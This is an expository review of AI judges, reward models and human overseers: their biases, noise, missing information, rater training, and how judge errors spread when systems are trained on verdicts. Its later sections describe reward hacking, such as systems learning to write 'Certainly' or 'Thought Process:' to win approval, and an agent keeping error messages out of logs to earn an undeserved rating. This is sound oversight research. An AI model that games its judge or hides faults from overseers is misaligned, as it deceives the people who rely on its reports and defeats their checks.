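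Tools can also make a good judge less accurate. The strongest judges were already right more than 97% of the time on easy programming problems, and the tools lowered accuracy there by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise. Results on mathematics were mixed.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) more directly distinguishes having access to a tool from using it well. In its tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could write and run code while choosing the better of two answers. On a collection of questions with known answers, its accuracy was 65.5% without code and 65.7% with it. On pairs of programs, where running code should help most, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.9%.

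The researchers then trained the model to use the tool, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for code that ran without errors. Its accuracy rose to 75.7% on the general collection and 69.3% on the programs. Some of this gain came from practice at judging, but judges trained the same way without code execution did worse on reasoning and on checking whether answers followed instructions.

In one example, the task was to write a letter all in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained judge counted by eye, found 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong one. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second answer wasn't all in capitals.

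Stronger models may need less training of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on the general collection as soon as it could run code, although it did slightly worse on several other tests.

A complete record can also be too long for a judge to use. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges agreed well with people on simple checks of coding agents' logs, such as whether an agent had used excessive resources. The AI judges struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions from start to finish, which required tracking every action in a long log.

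### Faults that the scoring system ignores

An overseer may notice a fault but have no way to act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated quality check with a full human review of conversations held by an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

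The AI judge attached to the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The quality check didn't use the scores or the notes, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule.

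The figure of 0 out of 23 therefore describes the whole system, and the judge itself may have detected many of those defects. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and failing conversations that have defects in them, but they haven't tested this.

The change might cause many false rejections. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of the conversations, while two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. The samples differ, but the gap suggests many of the notes were false alarms.

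Other defects were outside what the judge checked. In one conversation, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then asks the agent to confirm the order. To know whether the agent handled this correctly, a judge has to compare the agent's response with what the agent offered several turns earlier. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judge scored the latest reply without making that comparison.

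A judge that checks only final answers can similarly miss invalid reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined AI solutions to difficult science problems. Depending on the model, 8% to 44% of the answers that counted as correct came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula the solver was required to derive. An automated judge that read the reasoning found only 61% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed, so the true shares are probably higher.

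### Criticism from an AI assistant

An assistant can also write objections to another model's output for a person to consider when judging it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists such critique models among the early proposals for scalable oversight, citing Saunders and colleagues (2022).

The person then has to tell real faults from invented ones. Suppose an AI code reviewer objects to half of the wrong changes and 10% of the correct ones, rates within the range that Shen and colleagues measured. With Django's usual mix, about 200 of every 1,200 changes are wrong and 1,000 are correct. The reviewer would object to 100 of each, so half of its objections would be mistaken, and a person who accepted them all would reject 100 correct changes.

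Checking the objections helps, but it takes work. In another batch of coffee orders, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer tried to refute each one. These second reviews confirmed 85, refuted 22 and left 40 unsettled. The critics in debates were likewise most useful to judges who checked the critics' claims.

Developers can make checking easier by requiring an assistant to quote its evidence, but the assistant may invent the quotes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI judge that had to quote proof whenever it reported that an agent had run a certain command or agreed to run it. In early tests, the judge invented the quotes in most of these reports.

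*AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating AI agents, uses a program to discard any quote that doesn't appear in the cited file. This catches invented quotes but can't show that a real quote supports the conclusion. According to the study of malicious files, for example, a judge may quote an agent's statement that it did not run the command as proof that the agent ran it.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

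Bowman and colleagues' own experiment seemed to show that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant just by talking to it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, people and the model each got 57.2% right alone, while people who could question the model got 75.4%. On questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, people alone got 48.6% right, the model alone 59.2% and the two together 76.8%. Each result for people comes from only four participants, after the researchers excluded one exceptionally strong participant per task.

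Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest that the exam results may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This would raise accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake by the model.

This could explain the whole gain. With four options per question, someone who knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57.2%. If she instead accepts the model's answers on the remaining 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, she will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. That is almost exactly what people achieved with the model.

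The conversations give this explanation some support. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Questioning the model at length therefore doesn't seem to have been the main source of the gain. But people probably ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning was useless.

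This strategy stops working as models improve. Once a model has all the information the overseer has, she will overrule it only by mistake. If she makes no such mistakes, she will catch none of the model's errors, and the two together will be exactly as accurate as the model alone.

The results on the stories are more encouraging because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Participants reported asking the assistant for quotes and then finding them in the text. This let them check the evidence themselves instead of relying on the assistant's word.

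### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. Each question had two options and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that an AI system was right on exactly three-quarters of them, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

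In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half could also read an AI-written argument for each option. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received AI-written guidance, a list of six things to look up. Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

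| Who answered | First experiment | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the AI system | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI system and arguments or guidance | 73% | 73% |
| People without the AI system | 55% (no research) | 73% (online research) |

None of these groups did better on average than someone who accepted every AI answer. In the first experiment, people without the two arguments did significantly worse than that.

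People who saw the arguments moved less towards the AI system's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. But their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, and their Brier scores were worse. The system was right three-quarters of the time, so making people more sceptical of it also led them to give too little weight to correct answers.

The guidance in the main experiment didn't help either. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored slightly lower (72%, compared with 74%). This difference disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to help. The list for each of these questions contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants often didn't get the evidence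 they needed from it.

Participants still became much more confident. The average log odds reported by Recchia and colleagues correspond to a probability of about 53% for the right answer at the start and 79% after the research, or 76% with guidance. Much of this rise could have come from trusting GPT-4, which was usually right. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants also became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after their research.

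They did move less towards GPT-4's answers when these were wrong, so they had some useful information, but not enough to offset their growing confidence. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In an overseer, the result is a bias towards approval. The models date from 2023, and most participants weren't specialists, so experts might do better.

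### When does a search count as evidence?

Some participants said they had concluded that GPT-4's answer was correct because they found nothing to contradict it. A search that finds no error should reassure someone only to the extent that it was likely to expose one.

Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and a search contradicts 30% of its wrong answers but none of its right ones. If the search doesn't contradict an answer, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. If the search contradicted 90% of wrong answers, the chance would rise to 97%. An overseer who thinks the search catches 90% of wrong answers when it catches 30% will therefore be far too confident in the answers it doesn't contradict.

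It can therefore be reasonable to become more confident in a wrong answer. But average confidence across wrong answers should fall, because some searches will expose the error. With the weak search, it would fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment, average confidence rose, so either people gave too much weight to what they found or the available evidence on those 12 questions was misleading. The researchers don't report how confidence changed among people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

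Evidence is informative only if it would probably look different had the AI system been wrong. In one question, the task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, so looking up both words would be enough to choose between them. The AI-written guidance listed these two checks first, but it also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options. Confirming that phrase might make GPT-4's answer seem more trustworthy, but it couldn't show which option was right.

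A good software test is informative because a faulty program is likely to fail it. Looking directly at a spreadsheet's cells is also informative. Open-ended research is riskier because an overseer can find support for part of a wrong answer.

Overseers might also do better if they researched a question before seeing the AI system's answer. Participants in the main experiment stated their own view first, but did all their research after reading GPT-4's answer. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were about as accurate on average, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the other 106 participants, while the worst two got 50% and 58%.

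An overseer's independent answer can also warn the developer that the system may be wrong. If an overseer who is right 73% of the time makes mistakes independently of a system that is right 75% of the time, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions. When they agree, they will be right 89% of the time, and the developer can look more closely at the questions where they disagree. As in a panel, shared errors would make their agreement less reliable than this. If the overseer has already adopted the system's answer, her agreement is little evidence that it is right.

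## Does training the overseer remove bias or only noise?

Training aims to improve how well overseers judge the evidence they have. In the forecasting tournament, a tutorial designed to correct biases mostly reduced noise. The same could happen with overseers without anybody noticing, because some studies of training measure only how well the trainees agree with each other. Agreement rises when judges become less noisy, but also when they all learn the same mistake.

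Suppose a piece of work deserves 50 points out of 100, and three examiners give it 42, 50 and 58. They then attend a workshop that uses a model example marked 10 points too high, and afterwards they give 58, 60 and 62. The range of scores has shrunk from 16 points to 4, but the mean squared error has grown from about 43 to 103. Researchers could detect the larger error only by comparing the scores with the correct one. In practice, they often use a score agreed by a panel of experts, who may be wrong themselves.

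### Training people

Medical schools have studied this question in exams where an examiner watches a student carry out a clinical task and marks the performance. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of training for these examiners. Most programmes that tried to align examiners' marking used frame-of-reference training, in which examiners typically score recorded performances, compare their scores with those of experts or colleagues, and discuss the differences.

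Training had mixed effects on agreement and accuracy in a 2026 randomised trial by Yeates and colleagues, which involved 171 assessors from 12 medical schools. A 35-minute session with two example videos made no difference to overall accuracy. However, it reduced the variability of the most unusual assessors and helped assessors score a borderline performance more accurately. Borderline cases matter most when an overseer has to accept or reject something.

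Training can also change how strictly everyone judges. In a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues, doctors who had taken a 90-minute workshop were stricter than untrained doctors but not measurably more accurate. Pell and colleagues had earlier found that trained examiners gave lower marks, but their study had no expert scores for comparison, so the training may have corrected a bias towards leniency or created one towards severity.

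Watari and colleagues had better results with 36 physiotherapists. Those who took part in two 90-minute online discussions scored more accurately than the others, and still did a month later. The discussions did not help physiotherapists who were already accurate.

Training can improve one kind of agreement between raters and worsen another. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, raters of spoken English became more consistent after training but differed more in how severely they scored. If each candidate has only one rater, those differences become biases for or against particular candidates. By contrast, in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, exact agreement with an expert's ratings rose by 36% after training, and a measure of reliability between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64.

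Frame-of-reference training has a better record across workplaces. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled studies and concluded that the training improves accuracy. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report the pooled effect as half a standard deviation. At that size, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

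Some of this gain may come from practice rather than the lesson. *Rater training* separates the two in an experiment with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had. The lesson increased agreement but didn't make raters more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice did improve accuracy, and improved it more when raters received feedback.

Teaching people about biases is less reliable. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, warning raters about common errors, such as leniency, reduces those errors but can lower accuracy, possibly because raters who learn to distrust high marks withhold them from people who deserve them. In the researchers' own experiment with 85 students, those who studied biases did better on a quiz about them. But the students whose ratings of an employee's work came closest to the experts' had also learned what good performance looks like and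 how to observe it.

A written scoring guide may not be enough either. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, reports that a list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters and suggests that these raters may need to see and discuss examples of each level.

Feedback seems the most promising part of training, but it requires someone who knows the right answer. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, says that working exam raters rarely get immediate feedback because it takes too much effort to produce. Michael and colleagues could provide it in their debate experiment, where judges learned the correct answer after every debate. The judges were still overconfident when they felt most certain, and some ended debates too early, which the researchers think more training could prevent.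 They didn't compare judges with and without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

### Training AI judges

Developers train AI judges in two main ways. One is to have the judge imitate people. Labellers choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

chance that labellers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

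If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the model predicts that labellers will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. An answer's correctness affects its score only if it influenced those choices.

The other way is reinforcement learning on items with known answers. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and training makes responses with correct verdicts more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two of Meta's Llama models this way on 22,000 pairs of answers. For mathematics problems, the worse answer in each pair had the wrong result. Everyday requests have no single right answer, so the researchers produced the worse answer by having a model respond to an altered version of the request, which made the answer a poor fit for the original.

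On a test with known answers, where guessing would give 50%, training raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9%. The researchers also tried to stop the smaller model from favouring one position. They showed it each pair in both orders and, in one version, rewarded it only if it was right both times. The table shows its results on the same test, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracies.

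| Reward in training | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| For each correct verdict | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Ordinary training made the judge more accurate and less dependent on order. The stricter reward reduced the effect of order further but didn't improve accuracy. With the stricter reward, the share of pairs on which order mattered was 10.6 points lower than with ordinary training. The share that the judge got right in both orders was 4.8 points higher, but the share it got wrong in both orders was also 5.8 points higher, which a developer who measured only consistency would have missed.

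The training may also have replaced one position preference with another. On JudgeBench, the untrained model was 25 points more accurate in one order than in the other. After training with the stricter reward, it was 12 points more accurate in the opposite order.

A judge that scores each answer separately can't favour an answer because of its position. The smaller model trained this way was about as accurate as the others, at 58.5% if a tie counts as half right. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts on each pair raised the larger trained model's accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%, so random variation explains little of that model's remaining error.

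Unlike judges in 2023, the general-purpose models that Norman and colleagues tested had little bias towards long answers, but position bias remains and varies even between closely related models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. None of these models was trained specifically as a judge, so the results don't show what such training achieves. Training raised the score of Whitehouse and colleagues' smaller model from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style. This single overall score can't show whether the gain came from less bias, better use of information or both.

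### What a judge inherits from its labellers

Training a reward model on many labellers' choices largely cancels out their random mistakes, but not a preference they share. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the flattering answer about 0.4 points higher. A developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer will then get the flattering one every time, even though people chose it only 60% of the time.

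*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for labellers who prefer answers that agree with the user. The side these labellers favour depends on the opinion in the question, so the bias doesn't consistently favour one side of a debate. If people favour agreement with their own views, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers.

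Researchers have planted a bias in training data to test whether a reward model inherits it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a training set in which a flattering phrase was a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. The standard reward model was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than models trained with methods meant to resist such signals, especially when the phrase was common.

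A reward model can also be more biased than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on pairs of answers that isolated features such as flattery. These features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Across all the features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features appeared more often in the preferred answers in the training data, so the models could learn to rely on them even if they weren't why people chose those answers.

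Replacing human labellers with an AI model that follows written principles doesn't necessarily remove bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Google's Gemma, which was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages flattery, but the reward model still learned to reward it. The model adds up separate scores for named behaviours, so the researchers could prevent flattery from raising an answer's total score. This made the model less sensitive to users' opinions, but the method works only for biases that someone has named.

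Removing a bias can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports mixed results from a correction meant to stop reward models from giving in to a user's wrong suggestion. On one set of questions, the rate at which a model abandoned the right answer fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but for another model, on mathematics questions, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

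Labels would be more informative if they came with reasons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the short explanations that labellers had written for their choices. Without seeing the explanation, the judge learned to match the next-word probabilities of a copy of itself that could see it. On subjective questions, these judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. Explanations supply missing information about which qualities mattered, but a judge could also learn a labeller's bad reasons from them.

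### Correcting a bias without retraining

If a developer has already measured a judge's error rates, she can correct its average without changing the judge. This is called recalibration. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Its overall approval rate will be

approval rate = 0.90 × share correct + 0.30 × (1 − share correct)

Rearranging this gives

share correct = (approval rate − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)

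If the judge approves 62% of outputs, the share that are actually correct is (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 53%.

This corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. Out of 100 outputs, about 53 are correct, and the judge approves 48 of these along with 14 of the 47 wrong ones. The developer now knows that about 14 of the 62 approved outputs are wrong, but not which ones.

The correction also magnifies errors in the measured approval rate, especially for a weak judge. With the rates above, a 3-percentage-point error in the approval rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimate. If the judge approved 60% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, the same error would become 30 points.

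Recalibration can fail when the outputs change, because the judge's error rates may change too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that 15 AI judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, while difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they spotted wrong ones. Suppose the judge in the example moves to harder problems and approves only 75% of correct outputs. If 53% of the outputs are still correct, it will approve 54% of all outputs, and the old formula will give an estimate of only 40% correct. The estimate can also be too high. If instead the judged system starts writing more convincing wrong answers and the judge approves half of them, the formula will give 69%.

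Developers can also recalibrate a judge's stated probabilities, for example by moving them all closer to 50% if the judge is overconfident. This doesn't change their order, so a wrong answer rated above a correct one stays above it. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a judge rate 16 AI-written solutions to each of 184 hard geometry problems, then chose each final answer by a vote weighted by the ratings. With an untrained model as judge, the vote was right on 47.3% of problems, and recalibration raised this only to 47.8%. A judge less than a quarter of the size but trained for the task reached 53.4%.

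### From easy tasks to hard ones

Reinforcement learning and recalibration both need known answers. Training can help on tasks without known answers only if the judge's skill carries over from tasks that people can already check.

Yue and Qu's results suggest that some of the benefit of training a judge on easier problems carries over to hard ones. A majority vote among 16 solutions to each problem was right on 42.9% of the hard problems. Weighting the votes with a judge trained only on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, or about six more problems, though this result comes from a single training run. When the training also included hard problems, accuracy rose to 53.4%, a gain about three times as large.

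Training a judge on new problems can also make it worse at old ones. Yue and Qu retrained their judge on a harder set of problems, most of which an existing geometry program had failed to solve. At best, this raised accuracy on 81 test problems from 39.5% to 44.4%, a gain of only four problems. The version that reached 44.4% without mixing in more of the older training data lost 9 points on the earlier hard problems.

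Studies of AI models in general also disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones, and others in which hard examples worked better.

Skill may not carry over between subjects either. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the best small judges were right about 92–97% of mathematics solutions but only 76–80% of answers on a test of common sense, even though they could see the correct answers. These models had no special training as judges, but the gap shows that accuracy in mathematics is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Whitehouse and colleagues' larger judge gained 7 points on questions with known answers but only 0.4 points at predicting which answers people preferred. The smaller one gained about 4 points on each. People's preferences aren't ground truth, so these results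 don't show whether either judge improved on questions without known answers.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. If they had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so they must have caught some of their own errors. This gives some reason for optimism about hard tasks, since a judge may not need to be as capable as the system it judges.

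A judge trained on known answers may still learn to recognise correct results without learning to recognise sound reasoning. Yue and Qu labelled their training examples only by whether the final number was right. When GPT-5.4 examined the reasoning in 195 solutions with correct answers, it considered only 12 properly supported. People agreed with all 20 verdicts they reviewed. The solutions weren't chosen at random, so the true share could be different, but many solutions labelled "correct" clearly contained bad reasoning.

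Some safety research doesn't even have a correct final number. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems on human feedback isn't enough for such research, because people's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. A judge trained on that feedback has the same problem, since it could learn to predict what experts approve without learning when the experts are wrong.

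## What happens to each error when an AI system is trained on the overseer's verdicts?

A judge that has learned to predict approval will pass on its mistakes if developers use its verdicts to train another AI system. The system usually writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that the judge scores higher more likely. Over thousands of questions, the system may learn to earn high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

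In training, though not in a single verdict, it matters a great deal whether a mistake came from bias, missing information or noise. A system can learn to exploit an error only if the error keeps happening.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a system writes 16 answers to a question, and their quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A perfect judge would pick the best answer, which is on average 1.77 units above the mean.

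Now suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus noise with the same variance. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units above the mean. Quality and noise contribute equally to the differences in scores, so the winner's true quality is on average 1.25 units above the mean, and noise accounts for the rest.

Suppose training then makes the system's average answer resemble the winner, the spread stays the same, and the process repeats. The judge's noise is different each time, so the gain in quality carries over to the next round but the luck does not. After five rounds, quality has risen by 6.25 units, while a perfect judge would have raised it by 8.8. Two more rounds with the noisy judge would nearly make up the difference.

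Suppose instead that the judge has a fixed preference for confident wording, and that confidence varies as much as quality but is unrelated to it. The first round looks the same. The winner scores 2.5 units above the mean, half from quality and half from confidence. But confidence is a property of the answer, so the system learns it too. After five rounds, quality and confidence have each risen by 6.25 units, and the judge's scores have risen by 12.5, twice the real improvement in quality.

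So far, confidence has not lowered the quality of the answers. Now suppose each unit of confidence lowers quality by 0.3 units, because it takes up space the system could have used for checking. The judge still adds a full unit to the score for it, so each unit of confidence raises the score by 0.7 on balance. While the answers differ a lot in skill, with a standard deviation of 1, each round still raises quality by 1.14 units. Once the system has little left to learn and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.3, each round raises the score by 1.34 units but lowers quality by 0.28. A judge with noise instead of the preference for confidence would still raise quality at this stage, by about 0.29 units a round.

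Like Judge A's preference for proofs in the noise audit, this preference would count as noise in the BIN model, but in training it acts as a bias, because the system can learn to satisfy it. Conversely, a judge who is equally generous to every answer is biased, but that bias does no harm if training only compares answers to the same question.

### When errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error training can tolerate when the verdict is a simple yes or no. The key quantity is

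J = share of correct answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If a judge approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one on average, instead of 1 more. In the researchers' model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η (eta) sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the system sometimes gets the answer right and J is above 0, p falls towards 0, however slowly. If J is 0, the system learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks and saw the same turning point at 0.

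Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors with Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed every test result for some groups of answers to the same problem. Training with accurate results raised the model's score on new problems from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing the results for 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the margins of error allow larger losses. Reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

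The model could tolerate so many reversals because each reversed group cancels only one correct group. When 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel another 20%, which leaves 60% of the original signal.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.90 with the real tests, 0.87 with a 30B judge and 0.70 with a 4B judge. The score may have been lower with the 4B judge because its errors were persistent, unlike random reversals. But that judge also made more errors, and the researchers ran each judge only once.

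Random errors can harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in this kind of training. In one, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. In another, where training had a fixed length, random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the amount of noise. A system that learns more slowly may not catch up before training ends. False approvals also did more harm than false rejections at the same value of J.

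### When the system can learn the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an accurate judge to which they added one kind of error at a time.

| Planted error | Effect on the system's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false approvals or false rejections | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
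| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning, then recovery |
| Approves wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Approves anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 85.6% with an accurate judge, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The "python" error lowered accuracy more because a model that mentioned Python wrote out code it couldn't run and made up the result, while a model that began with "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic. In both cases, nearly every answer eventually earned the full reward, so the rewards no longer favoured correct answers.

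False rejections did less damage because the models could learn to avoid them. When the judge rejected answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. The exception is when a judge rejects every answer in a subject, because the system then has nothing to learn from. These results suggest that if an overseer has to lean one way during training, leaning towards rejection is usually safer.

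Judges used in practice also have preferences that a system could learn. *One Bias After Another* reports that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. Labellers can pass on such preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions may come to share them.

The exploits can be crude. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a system learned to write little more than "Thought Process:" because its AI judge tended to approve answers that began that way. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

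Some persistent errors in the reward can speed up learning, though, for example by giving mediocre answers less credit than they deserve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a system can get stuck for a long time on such answers when they earn a moderate reward.

### Faults that go unpunished

When the overseer lacks information, training removes only the faults she can see. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are faulty. The overseer can see the fault in 10 of them, but the other 10 involve something she never sees, so she approves those. Training penalises the visible faults until they disappear, leaving only about 10 faulty outputs in 100. The system has improved, but the overseer now approves all of its faulty outputs instead of half, although her judgment hasn't changed.

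The result is worse if hiding a fault is easier than fixing it. The system might turn the 10 visible faults into hidden ones, and 20 outputs in 100 would still be faulty. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simple example in which an AI agent runs commands on a user's computer and a person rates its work from a log file. An agent that keeps error messages out of the log can earn a better rating than it deserves.

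The person's suspicion can also distort what the agent learns. In the same example, the agent can install software with a setting that logs every detail. The person would rather not read the log after a successful installation, but the agent may still learn to use the setting so that the person doesn't underrate its work. Making the person more sceptical therefore doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

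In both cases, missing information leads to errors in a predictable direction. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-written safety research. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Debate as part of training

A critic during training could help with both hidden faults and learnable preferences. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report an improvement. But it assigned debaters to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it couldn't show whether debate improves a system's own answers.

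Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it stayed fixed throughout. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the start, but that model soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

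In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote a critique of the solution for the judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

The researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while this correlation steadily fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation persisted for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

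| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Staying near the peak is more useful in practice than this gain, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

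Averaging eight verdicts removed seven-eighths of the variance caused by the judge's random noise, but the solver still learned to exploit the judge. The damage therefore probably came from persistent errors, although the experiment didn't measure the components of the judge's error separately.

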